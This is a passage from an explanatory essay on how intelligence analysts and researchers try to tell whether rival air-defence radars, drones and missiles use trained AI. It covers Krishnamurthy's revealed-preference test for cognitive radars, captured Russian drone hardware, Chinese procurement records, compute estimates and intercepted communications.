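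A determined rival could look for a pattern instead by repeatedly flying past the battery, which would be dangerous, and noting when its fire-control radar locks on. If the battery always reacts above one speed, whatever the angle of descent, it may be using a written threshold. If it reacts at lower speeds when the descent is steeper, it may be adding up a score, as the four-number model did. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a decision tree, a common kind of trained model, splits its data at sharp thresholds, and engineers can write a weighted score by hand. Even a suspiciously precise threshold can mislead, since an engineer who typed in 500 knots would produce a cut-off of about 257 metres per second, which looks like a value fitted by a computer.

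A change in a system's behaviour over time does not prove that the system learns. Suppose a battery fires at a decoy in March and ignores the same type in June. It may have learned from its mistake, but a contractor may equally have sent new rules, or an officer may have changed a setting, as Aegis crews do when they edit their doctrine statements. Change within a single engagement is even weaker evidence, since Kalman filters and Phalanx both adjust during an engagement without learning. A battery whose behaviour never changes may still contain a trained model, because engineers normally freeze a model's parameters before they install it.

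### A test for cognitive radars

A *cognitive radar* adapts its emissions to the situation to optimise an objective, for instance by spending more time on a target that manoeuvres unpredictably. An outsider could easily take this for learning. Vikram Krishnamurthy, an engineer at Cornell University, has spent several years on a formal test for such radars, which is probably the most rigorous attempt to infer from a sensor's behaviour how it makes decisions. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020), funded by the US Air Force's research office, sets out the test.

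The observer flies drones within range of the radar and divides the time into periods called epochs. In each epoch, the way the drones fly is the *probe*, and the radar's adjustment to it is the *response*. In the version for a radar that switches its beam between several drones, the response is the fraction of its time that the radar gives to each drone, which a receiver on that drone can estimate. The probe is a list with one number per drone, which measures how precisely the radar can already predict where that drone will be. The more smoothly a drone flies, the higher its number.

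Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat these numbers as prices, an idea they take from economics. An economist who wants to know whether a shopper has consistent preferences can't look inside the shopper's head, but can record what the shopper buys with one dollar as prices change. Here the radar is the shopper and its time is what it "buys". A drone that the radar already predicts well is expensive, so the radar has an incentive to spend more of its time on the others. For two drones, with prices $\alpha(1)$ and $\alpha(2)$ and time fractions $\beta(1)$ and $\beta(2)$, the *budget constraint* is

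$$\alpha(1)\beta(1) + \alpha(2)\beta(2) \le 1$$

or $\alpha\cdot\beta \le 1$ for short. The limit could be any positive number, since a change of units turns it into 1. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also have a version for radars that adjust the shape of their pulses. There the probe is how strongly the target manoeuvres, the response is how precise the radar makes its measurements, and the budget caps the ratio of signal to noise.

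In this framework a radar is cognitive if one fixed objective $U$ explains every response. In each epoch $t$, the response $\beta_t$ has to give the highest value of $U$ that the budget allows:

$$\beta_t \in \arg\max_{\alpha_t\cdot\beta\,\le\,1} U(\beta)$$

The observer doesn't know $U$ and assumes only that it increases when the radar spends more time on any drone. Without that assumption, any behaviour would pass the test, because if $U$ were constant, whatever the radar did would maximise it.

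In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that the observer doesn't need to guess $U$. According to *Afriat's theorem*, such an objective exists if and only if there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$, one of each per epoch, that satisfy

$$u_s - u_t - \lambda_t\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta_s - \beta_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every pair of epochs } s, t$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the radar's response in epoch $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the rate at which a little extra budget would have increased that utility. The term $\alpha_t\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_t)$ is how much more of the budget response $s$ would have used than response $t$ in epoch $t$. If response $s$ would have used less, the term is negative and the inequality requires $u_s$ to be lower than $u_t$, because the radar chose response $t$ when it could have chosen response $s$ with budget to spare.

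The inequalities are easiest to derive for a smooth objective with diminishing returns. The graph of such an objective never rises above its tangent, so $U(\beta_s) \le U(\beta_t) + \nabla U(\beta_t)\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_t)$, where the gradient $\nabla U$ measures how fast $U$ rises with each component. At the best affordable point, the gradient is proportional to the prices, so $\nabla U(\beta_t) = \lambda_t\alpha_t$. Substituting this and writing $u_t$ for $U(\beta_t)$ gives Afriat's inequalities. In the other direction, anyone who has found suitable numbers can build an objective from them:

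$$U(\beta) = \min_t\,\{u_t + \lambda_t\,\alpha_t\cdot(\beta-\beta_t)\}$$

A record of 50 epochs produces about 2,500 inequalities in 100 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

### Two radars and two probes

Suppose an observer sends two radars the probe (1, 2), which makes the second drone twice as demanding as the first, and then the probe (2, 1), which does the reverse. The radars respond as follows.

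| | Radar A | Radar B |
|---|---|---|
| Response to probe (1, 2) | (0.6, 0.2), cost 1 | (0.2, 0.4), cost 1 |
| Response to probe (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.6), cost 1 | (0.4, 0.2), cost 1 |
| Cost of each response at the other probe's prices | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Radar A's behaviour is consistent with optimising. When the prices were (1, 2), its other response would have cost 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4, which was over budget. The response it chose at those prices would likewise have been over budget at the other prices, so its choices never conflict. Setting both values of $u$ to 0 and both values of $\lambda$ to 1 makes the left side of each inequality −0.4, as required. The radar could, for example, be maximising the smaller of $\beta(1)+2\beta(2)$ and $2\beta(1)+\beta(2)$.

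Radar B is not consistent. When the prices were (1, 2), it chose (0.2, 0.4) although (0.4, 0.2) would have cost only 0.8. It could have had (0.4, 0.2) and a little more time on both drones, so it must value (0.2, 0.4) more highly. When the prices were (2, 1), it did the opposite. Afriat's inequalities become

$$u_2 - u_1 + 0.2\lambda_1 \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_1 - u_2 + 0.2\lambda_2 \le 0$$

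Adding them gives $0.2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\le 0$, which is impossible because both values of $\lambda$ are positive. No fixed objective fits Radar B.

Two probes make a weak test, though. A radar contradicts itself here only if, in both probes, it spends less than a third of its budget on the drone that is easier to track. A radar that split its budget at random would do this one time in nine, so it would pass the test eight times in nine. More epochs give it more chances to contradict itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated 50 epochs and confirmed that a radar maximising any of three different objectives passed, while one that responded at random failed with high probability.

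Passing the test tells the observer that some objective fits, but many others will fit too. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that a finite record can never show that the true objective has a sudden jump or lacks diminishing returns, because a smoother objective will always explain the same choices. The same kind of limit applied to the table of ten thousand engagements. The observer can still use the whole set of fitting objectives to narrow down what the radar will do next, which helps anyone who wants to jam it.

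The test also requires the observer to know the prices the radar uses. In the beam-switching version, Krishnamurthy and colleagues assume that the radar tracks each drone with a Kalman filter and that both sides know how noisy the measurements are. If the radar were also tracking a third aircraft that the observer did not know about, its behaviour might look inconsistent even though it was optimising correctly.

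### What happens when the measurements are noisy

A real observer would measure the responses with some error, and a small error can make a consistent radar look inconsistent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore add an allowance $\Phi$ to the inequalities and use the measured responses $\bar\beta$:

$$u_s - u_t - \lambda_t\,\alpha_t\cdot(\bar\beta_s - \bar\beta_t) \le \lambda_t\Phi$$

A computer finds the smallest allowance for measurement error, $\Phi$, that makes them solvable. It then simulates the measurement errors many times to estimate how large an allowance the errors alone could require. If fewer than, say, 5% of the simulations require an allowance at least as large as the observed $\Phi$, the observer concludes that the radar is not cognitive. This caps the chance of wrongly rejecting a cognitive radar at 5%.

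For Radar B the smallest allowance is 0.2. Suppose the observer measured each time fraction with a typical error of 0.1. Errors of that size would require an allowance of 0.2 or more about half the time, so the observer could not reject Radar B and would still call it cognitive. The procedure assumes that a radar is cognitive unless there is strong evidence against it. An observer with poor receivers will therefore tend to classify radars as cognitive when they are not, which is the more alarming mistake for a nervous government.

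In simulations by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a radar divided its time among three drones over 20 epochs, again with a typical error of 0.1. When the probes, meaning the drones' flight patterns, were chosen at random, cognitive and non-cognitive radars gave almost identical results, and the detector called the non-cognitive radar cognitive essentially every time. After a computer adjusted the probes over 200 rounds to make the two radars easier to tell apart, the detector made this mistake about 20% of the time.

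That improvement is probably a best case. The computer tuned the probes against a simulated radar that was known to be non-cognitive and picked new priorities at random in every epoch. A real radar that doesn't optimise is more likely to follow a fixed routine. The observer would have to guess that routine to tune the probes, and some routines would still pass as optimising.

### How a radar can hide its objective

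A radar's designers may not want a rival to work out its objective. Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adversarial Radar Inference*, asked how to design "a smart sensor that acts dumb". One answer is to have the radar choose slightly worse responses than it could. The objectives that fit a record of its responses form a region that includes the true one. If the radar always responds optimally, its true objective usually lies well away from the edge of that region, and an observer who picks a central objective will be roughly right. Slightly worse responses can put the true objective near the edge, where a central guess is less accurate.

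Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*, worked out the smallest changes in behaviour that would hide a radar's objective. (Berry works for the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which partly funded the research.) The size of the change depends on the objective. In their simulation, a radar with a quadratic objective had to deviate about a tenth as much as one with a linear objective for the same amount of masking. This version assumes that the observer measures everything perfectly. The altered record still barely passes the test for optimisation, so the observer could correctly conclude that the radar optimises something but be misled about what.

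When measurements are noisy, the radar can also try to make the observer's detector reject the radar's true objective. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry's *Meta-Cognition* (2022) reports a simulation of this over 20 epochs, with the detector set to the usual 5% significance level. With very light masking, the true objective failed the test with a probability of 0.11, at a performance loss of 0.001. Heavier masking raised the probability to 0.68 at a loss of 0.043, and still heavier masking raised it to 0.74 at a loss of 0.077.

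Pattanayak and colleagues don't give a unit for the loss, but a radar that optimised fully in their simulation would score about 1.2 per epoch, so a loss of 0.043 is less than 4% of that score even if it recurs in every epoch. The loss figures are rough, because the computer evidently didn't find the smallest possible loss each time. The heaviest masking reached a probability of 0.93 with a loss of only 0.05, while weaker masking had a loss of 0.077.

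The 0.68 is the probability that the radar's *true* objective fails. The observer's detector rejects the radar only if *every* objective fails, which is less likely, so the figure does not mean that the radar fools the observer 68% of the time. Another reason to avoid that reading is that the simulated observer had very poor data, with measurement errors that were on average about twice as large as the responses. The results do support the more modest claim that a radar can make its true objective look like a bad explanation of its behaviour without giving up much performance.

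The same team extended the idea to hiding a radar's resource limits instead of its objective. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, assume that the observer doesn't suspect masking. An observer who did suspect it could change the probes or distrust the result, and the radar's designers could plan for that. They leave these responses to future work.

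### Optimising is not learning

Even if the measurements were perfect and the radar did not disguise its behaviour, the test would not show whether the radar contains a trained model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues define a cognitive radar as one that maximises an objective within a constraint, whether or not it was trained. They do write that such radars "learn" about their targets, but in their model this means estimating a target's position and speed with a tracker such as the Kalman filter, which is hard-coded.

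An engineer can easily write a rule that passes the test. Suppose the rule makes a radar spend half its budget on each drone, which requires only division. The radar would respond to the probes (1, 2) and (2, 1) with (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Each response would cost 1.25 at the other probe's prices, which is more than the budget of 1, so the record is consistent with maximising an objective. The radar would pass with any number of probes, because an equal split maximises $\beta(1)\times\beta(2)$, one of the objectives that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used in their simulations.

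Now suppose the engineer wants the radar to track most closely whichever drone it can already predict best, perhaps because it is most likely to hit that one. The engineer writes a rule that gives each drone time in proportion to its price and uses up the budget. The responses are (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2), the same as Radar B's, so the radar fails. A trained model would likewise pass if it copied the equal split and fail if it copied the proportional rule, because the result depends on the pattern of choices, whichever kind of software produced it.

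A radar that was learning during the test might well fail it. The theorem requires one fixed objective for the whole record, and a radar that is still trying different actions may make one choice in the morning and the opposite choice in the afternoon. It might pass once its behaviour had settled. An observer who took failure as the sign of a simple, old-fashioned radar could therefore dismiss one that was learning.

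Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph extends the test but does not remove this limit. It includes ways to measure how close a radar comes to passing, such as the largest share of the record that a single objective can explain, which is half for Radar B. It also covers groups of radars. An observer who can measure a group's total power, and at least part of each radar's own, can test whether the radars divide the work so that none could do better without another doing worse. A group that passed might be sharing a trained model, or it might equally be following a central schedule that engineers wrote.

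In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated radar chases a target that uses a neural network to infer the radar's objective in real time. The radar plans without a trained model, by trying out many possible moves and favouring those that score best on a formula the researchers chose. A learned observer is therefore studying a hard-coded optimiser, roughly the reverse of the situation that worries the analyst.

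Two papers from 2026 treat detecting an optimiser as one part of a larger field called "inverse cognition". *Inverse Quickest Change Detection* (2026) applies such detection to systems that watch a signal for a sudden change. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) concerns the next step, in which the observer works out how the other side's sensor has estimated the observer's own position. This could reveal how accurate the sensor is, which for many military purposes matters more than what is inside it. But it may take a lot of data. In *Adversarial Radar Inference*, Krishnamurthy describes a case in which the variance of the estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, so reducing it tenfold would take a thousand times as much data, compared with ten times as much for an ordinary Kalman filter.

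The last chapter of Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph comes closest to the analyst's question. Krishnamurthy considers a sensor that is still learning its strategy by trial and error, and shows how an observer could estimate its objective from the steps it takes. But the method assumes that the sensor is learning and includes no way to check whether it is.

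## What intelligence agencies and researchers can learn from other evidence

An analyst who can't tell from a battery's behaviour what software it runs can examine captured weapons, documents, a rival's computing power, and information from spies and intercepted communications. None of these fully answers all three questions about existence, performance and use, but some come close to answering one.

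### Processors in captured drones

Captured weapons are the most direct evidence, because investigators can take them apart. Air-defence batteries are rarely captured, so the best-documented cases are Russian drones and missiles that came down in Ukraine. Since 2025, Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly found a Jetson Orin inside them, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and can run an image-recognition model in flight.

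| Russian weapon | Onboard computer | Link to an operator | What investigators reported about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone, 2025 | Jetson Orin | Modem in mid-2025, none by autumn | Reportedly a trained image-recognition network |
| Molniya attack drone, July 2026 | Jetson Orin | No antenna | Unencrypted, with terrain images and target types |
| S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, August 2026 | Jetson Orin | Not reported | Nothing |
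| Orion reconnaissance and strike drone | No advanced computer | Remotely piloted | Nothing |

The Russian V2U drone shows why the parts around the processor matter. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate concluded that the drone could find and select targets using AI. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) notes that the directorate also found a router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, which let an operator fly the drone by video. Either the software or a person could therefore have been choosing the targets.

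Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that captured V2U drones from June and July 2025 contained modems, while those from October and November had no communication system. Nobody can steer a drone that cannot receive instructions, so the missing modem is better evidence of autonomy than the processor is. However, a drone without a modem could still be flying to coordinates entered before launch.

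Bondar cites a May 2025 report that seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. She takes this as a sign that the drones selected their own targets as a group. But V2Us captured a month later still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven.

A processor alone proves little about the software it runs. When Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin in the S-71 missile, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. This caution was right because a Jetson can run any program that fits on it. For example, it could use formulas written by engineers to compare camera images with stored pictures of the ground, as the American Tomahawk cruise missile did in the 1980s.

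Commentators have been less careful with the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relays a Ukrainian general's description of one version as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. An analyst in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* compares the same Nvidia module in a Shahed to a missile's seeker head, a decades-old technology that guides the last part of the flight. These descriptions suggest very different weapons, but the module could be used in either.

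The lack of a powerful processor is also weaker evidence against AI than it looks. Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion drone, has advertised AI features since 2021. Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found ordinary American electronics and no computer powerful enough for demanding image recognition, and Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted drone with limited automated assistance. That seems right for the aircraft. But Kronshtadt's most concrete claim was about the operator's workstation, which stays on the ground, so it would not be in the wreckage. A small trained model, such as the four-number model in the earlier radar example, could also run on an ordinary processor.

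Counting parts can mislead too. Bondar counts 705 "AI-relevant" components in Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from American companies. The total includes memory chips and sensors, which almost any modern drone needs, so it's a better guide to Russia's supply chain than to its software. Ukraine's public database of parts from Russian weapons held 6,377 component records in November 2026, and Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, found only nine from Nvidia. This low count doesn't mean the module is rare. The nine records cover several families of drone and one missile, but not the Molniya.

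### What recovered software adds

Software is much stronger evidence. A trained model is stored as a file of fitted parameters, usually with a list of the categories it can recognise. An investigator who finds such a file knows that the drone carried a learned component and roughly what its developers built it to detect.

The clearest published case comes from Zaporizhzhia, where drones hit a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Ukrainian officials said the drone's Jetson computer was not encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images it used to stay on course. They also examined its code, which they said showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack. On their account, an operator sends the drone towards a place such as a petrol station, and the drone itself then picks out an object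 such as a propane tank.

This is good evidence that Russia has put trained target recognition into some drones, but weaker evidence about the one that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the fatal one doesn't appear in the article. The description of the code also comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Outside experts could check the description if Ukraine released the files.

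The Molniya also shows why an aircraft's name is a poor guide to its software. The drones in Zaporizhzhia apparently had the same kind of airframe as the mass-produced versions but very different software. Bondar describes the guidance in the mass-produced versions as much simpler. An operator locks onto a target, and the software follows a moving, high-contrast object even if the radio link fails. It doesn't classify what it is following. Engineers can write a tracker like that by hand, so a standard Molniya may contain no trained model, even though people routinely call its guidance AI.

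Bondar says the V2U's software "reportedly" runs a trained YOLOv5 network, a widely available program for finding objects in images. She adds that it recognises things by contrast, shape and motion instead of by category. This is a little odd, because YOLOv5 normally labels each object it finds by category. The developers may have modified it, or someone may have garbled the description before it became public.

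If investigators recover a working copy of a model, they can also test it on thousands of pictures of tanks, buses and propane tanks and count its mistakes, which they cannot do with only a processor. The results would still depend on whether the pictures resembled what the drone's camera records in flight, as the US Air Force learned from its overconfident target recogniser. Meduza gives no accuracy figure for the Molniya.

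Investigators can't count on finding readable files. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that an enemy can copy the hardware of Ukraine's drones within weeks, but that encryption considerably slows the copying of their AI software. Russia could encrypt its modules too. The findings also go out of date. Kronshtadt sells a system, Mushtra-E, that retrains drones' neural networks on the user's own recent images, and one version is for units in the field. If Russian units use it widely, a drone captured in March may run a different model from one launched in June.

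Analysts can learn little from captured software about how a military used it. An operator may have been able to switch the model off, and orders about when to do so would be at a headquarters, not in the drone.

### SIPRI's survey of nuclear-armed states

Most weapons never fall into a rival's hands, so researchers rely heavily on documents. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) was an early systematic attempt to do this. It uses official statements, press reports and expert literature on the nuclear-armed states to tabulate where each had adopted AI in its nuclear forces and related systems.

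Of the 13 entries in the American table, ten are marked "yes" for whether AI was in use and three are marked "no or unclear". Those three are hypersonic weapons, for which Boulanin and colleagues could say only that machine learning and autonomy "may be used". For one of these weapons, they relied partly on photographs of a prototype under a bomber's wing.

The label "no or unclear" can mean either that investigators have good reason to think a missile contains no AI or that they have no idea. A reader who takes it as a "no" will underestimate the country, and the mistake will be largest for the most secretive states. Boulanin and colleagues found far more public information about the United States than about other countries. They wrote that, without official sources, they could say little about which military uses of AI interested Russia most.

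The ten "yes" entries can mislead in the other direction, because none of them was a learned weapon in service. Eleven of the 13 projects were still in research and development, one was in production, and only the Aegis missile-defence system, which uses written rules, was in service. Boulanin and colleagues state that the AI then in use in the American armed forces was "traditional, hard-coded AI" and did not draw on recent advances in machine learning. Most drones reputed to navigate autonomously were following a list of coordinates that a person had typed in.

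The survey, which lists Project Maven as research, is too old to show what any of these countries has in 2026.

### What China's military asks for and buys

Procurement records are more specific than strategy papers, because a military that wants a product has to describe it to suppliers. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, then read many by hand.

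The requests cover nearly every kind of military information work, but none were for major weapon systems. The PLA wanted software to detect ships and submarines, to forecast political unrest from news and social media, and to make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was trying out prototypes.

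Documents like these can include the method a system uses, which an outside observer of a weapon can't see. One request was for signal analysis using "weak supervision", a machine-learning technique that trains on data with incomplete or imprecise labels. Another was for a system that supports deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. If the PLA bought what it asked for, those products contain learned components.

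The main uncertainty is which proposals led to a working product. Probasco and colleagues say that the requests don't show this, and that they have no information about how well any of the systems perform. They sometimes had to guess whether a request involved AI. Requests for network security seldom mentioned an AI technique, but the researchers tended to include those that called for collecting large amounts of data. The documents have also gone offline, and the researchers left out references to individual requests because of their sensitivity, so other scholars can't easily check how the researchers interpreted the requests.

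Signed contracts are a step closer to a capability. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (September 2025) looked at 338 organisations that had won AI-related contracts from the PLA. Nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that report no state ownership, which together won 764 contracts, or about three each. The largest individual suppliers were still state defence companies and universities with long-standing military ties. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, so an agency that watched only the old arms manufacturers would miss many of the firms involved. It would be harder to tell how much the nontraditional vendors contribute, because a contract might be for a targeting model or for a few labelled images.

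Totals of this kind depend heavily on definitions. The data company Datenna searched over 850,000 PLA procurement records going back to 2020 for two Chinese words that it translates as "smart" and "intelligence". Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) reports 1,617 matches. Probasco and colleagues found more than five times as many in just two years, counting anything that might involve AI, including data collection and hardware that could support it. A search for "smart" could pick up an ordinary security gate and miss a request that mentions a neural network. Either method can be used to track changes over time if it is applied consistently, but neither counts China's military AI systems.

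### Papers, patents and budgets

Scientific papers are good evidence of what a country's researchers know how to do, but poor evidence of what its soldiers have. A Chinese analyst who read the papers on cognitive radar that the US Air Force's research office and Lockheed Martin helped to fund would learn that both are interested in radars that hide their objectives. But the results come from simulations, so they don't show that any American radar works this way. An absence of new papers can also mislead, because a research group that stops publishing on target recognition may have moved to secret work or run out of money.

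A patent describes an invention in more detail than most papers do, because the applicant has to explain how it works. But applicants often patent things they never build, and governments can keep militarily sensitive patents secret. The number of patents or papers is even weaker evidence, because officials can set targets for it. Russia's AI strategy calls for 450 papers a year at top conferences and another 450 in journals by 2030. Researchers could meet those targets without improving any weapons.

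Armed forces also grade their own technology. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the Russian military rates its computer vision at readiness levels 6 to 9. On the usual nine-point scale, level 6 is a prototype that has worked in realistic conditions, and level 9 is a system proven in operation. The range is wide enough to cover both an experiment and a standard weapon, but it suggests that Russian officers think computer vision is past the laboratory stage.

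Budgets also often lump AI with other technologies, and small AI projects hardly show up in them. Boulanin and colleagues found that Russia had set aside 125 billion roubles (about $1.9 billion) for a civilian programme covering AI, big data and quantum technologies in 2019–24. An outsider can't tell how much of that paid for AI, let alone for AI that ended up in weapons.

Analysts can learn something about a country's priorities from its spending, but not whether a given weapon contains a model or how well the model works. Cheap weapons can matter a great deal. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. Putting a $300 computer in each would have cost $660,000, which no analyst would notice in the budget of a country at war. Conversely, a large budget for "military AI" may go to offices, data storage and projects that fail.

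### Why satellites miss the models that go into weapons

Analysts now commonly use satellite images of data centres to estimate a country's AI power. A centre for training large models needs big buildings, a large electricity supply and a lot of cooling equipment, all of which are hard to hide. Analysts can combine the images with figures on chip sales to estimate *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to fit a model to data. This works reasonably well for the largest general models, but it doesn't work for a model that recognises vehicles or aircraft in camera images.

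ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, is a convenient example. Researchers usually train it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled pictures. Running the network once on one picture takes about 4 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 8 × 10⁹ operations. Training takes about three times as much, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, so the cost is about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per picture. A typical training run goes through the whole collection 90 times:

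$$1.28\times10^{6} \times 90 \times 2.4\times10^{10} \approx 3\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

Rules for large AI models start at far higher levels of training computation. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. These thresholds are more than three million and more than 30 million times the computation used to train ResNet-50.

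A chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could train ResNet-50 on a desk in about eight hours. To reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 13,000 such chips running together, and a satellite would have a good chance of spotting the building. A military classifier might need more computation than ResNet-50, including many failed attempts, but even a thousand training runs of ResNet-50's size would use less than 1/3,000 of the lower threshold.

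Russia's AI strategy, as Bondar reports it, aims to expand the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. If all of the original capacity could work on one job at full speed, it would need more than four years to reach 10²⁵ operations but only about 40 seconds to train ResNet-50. An intelligence analyst who judged Russia by its data centres would correctly conclude that it couldn't train the largest models, but might also wrongly conclude that it couldn't put trained models into drones.

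Chip counts can be incomplete in a similar way. The Jetson modules in Russian weapons are cheap commercial products, small enough that a few thousand fit in a van. As Jackson points out, they kept turning up long after Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in March 2022.

Larger models do have military uses, such as summarising intelligence or helping officers to plan, but a state can avoid most of the computation needed for training by adapting a model that someone else has trained and released. Bondar reports that Russian developers build on Llama and Mistral from Western companies and on Qwen and DeepSeek from China. The original training took place in data centres outside Russia, so satellite images of Russia would not show them.

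### Spies and intercepted communications

Secret intelligence can reveal things that the other sources can't. An agent at a contractor, or a hacker in its network, could copy a model and its test results, which would prove that the model exists and give some evidence of how well it works. Intercepted orders could show whether crews have permission to leave a weapon in automatic mode, which is hard to learn in any other way.

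The lack of a signal can also be informative. Meduza reports that the drones over Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six and that none of them transmitted by radio. Radio silence is consistent with autonomous flight, but also with control through a long fibre-optic cable or with a preset route. A teardown of the wreckage helped rule out the cable. Together, the interception and the teardown were more convincing than either would have been alone.

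People who use a weapon often know less about its software than analysts would like. In an interview, an operator of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, described an AI feature called "Ira" that he can switch on for the final approach and that "takes over and does the job". Bondar traced the name to IRRA, an image-recognition system that the manufacturer ZALA Aero advertises for its civilian drones. The operator's account was a useful lead, but he was describing his experience of using the feature, and he may not have known whether it relied on a trained network or a simpler tracker.

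The Lancet also shows why analysts should compare sources. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* concludes from the drone's Jetson module and Nvidia software that it can seek and track objects autonomously. But when ZALA Aero publicised a Lancet strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told Bondar's team that the final manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. Both could be right, since the Lancet may be able to finish an attack alone and its operator may have chosen to steer that day. Judging software from behaviour is unreliable, so the specialists' view shouldn't count for too much either.

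Human sources can lie, exaggerate or repeat rumours, and officers whose messages are intercepted may believe what a salesman told them. An order that a spy copies in peacetime may be changed or dropped on the first day of a crisis. Agencies can rarely publish such evidence because it could expose the agent, so other governments have to take their conclusions largely on trust.

### The gap between American and Chinese AI

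Public debate about Chinese military AI often starts with how far China's best general models trail America's. That is a different question, and it is also hard to settle. President Trump says that "we are leading China, and all others". Probasco and colleagues agree that China trails in the most advanced models, but call it competitive with the United States in developing large language models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and "frequently off target", and expect different parties to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

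The disagreement comes partly from what people measure. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model in June that matches the test scores of an American model released the previous December. That looks like a gap of six months. If the American company had been using its model internally since September, the gap is nine months. If the test involved writing software instead of answering science questions, the Chinese model might match an American one from March, and the gap would be three months. All three figures could be accurate, and an official could quote whichever one supported their argument.

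More importantly, the gap is a poor guide to weapons in service. An army can use a model that finds vehicles in drone footage without having the world's best language model. It needs pictures of those vehicles, a cheap processor, and the willingness to buy the model and train people to use it. Bondar finds that Russia isn't trying to compete at the frontier of AI, yet she judges that it has probably already used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Probasco and colleagues make a similar point about China, arguing that even if American companies have the most advanced models, the American military won't necessarily be ahead in using AI.

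The gap still matters, because stronger general models can help with cyberattacks, planning and intelligence analysis, and can help engineers write the software for other weapons. A country with a clear lead in general models has an advantage in those areas if its military can get access to the models and is organised to use them. It is hard to tell from a ranking of chatbots whether a military is organised to use them.

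Official American assessments focus on China's intentions. In its 2024 report to Congress, the Pentagon described "multi-domain precision warfare" as the PLA's core operational concept, in which AI helps find and strike weak points in an enemy's military systems. In an earlier report, it said the main theory behind China's way of war was probably "system destruction warfare", which means paralysing an enemy by hitting targets such as sensors and communication networks. Probasco and colleagues found requests that fit these concepts, including many for ways to track American ships and counter satellites.

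The match between the PLA's doctrine and what it seeks to buy makes it fairly likely that the PLA means what it writes about AI, but it is much weaker evidence of what Chinese units can do today. A contract to maintain or retrain a named system would be better evidence of current capability, because militaries seldom pay to maintain systems they don't use. Probasco and colleagues recommend continued monitoring of public records partly to catch such early signs of deployment.

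## Disputed claims about AI weapons in Ukraine and Libya

The missile battery in the analyst's footage has a close real-life counterpart. In May 2023, Russian media reported that an S-350 Vityaz, a truck-mounted air-defence system that entered service around 2020, had shot down Ukrainian aircraft by itself using artificial intelligence. Similar disputes surround a Turkish drone in Libya's civil war and the air defences that Ukraine has been building. In each case, it helps to ask who made the claim, what anyone observed, which explanations fit, and what evidence would settle it.

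### Russia's S-350

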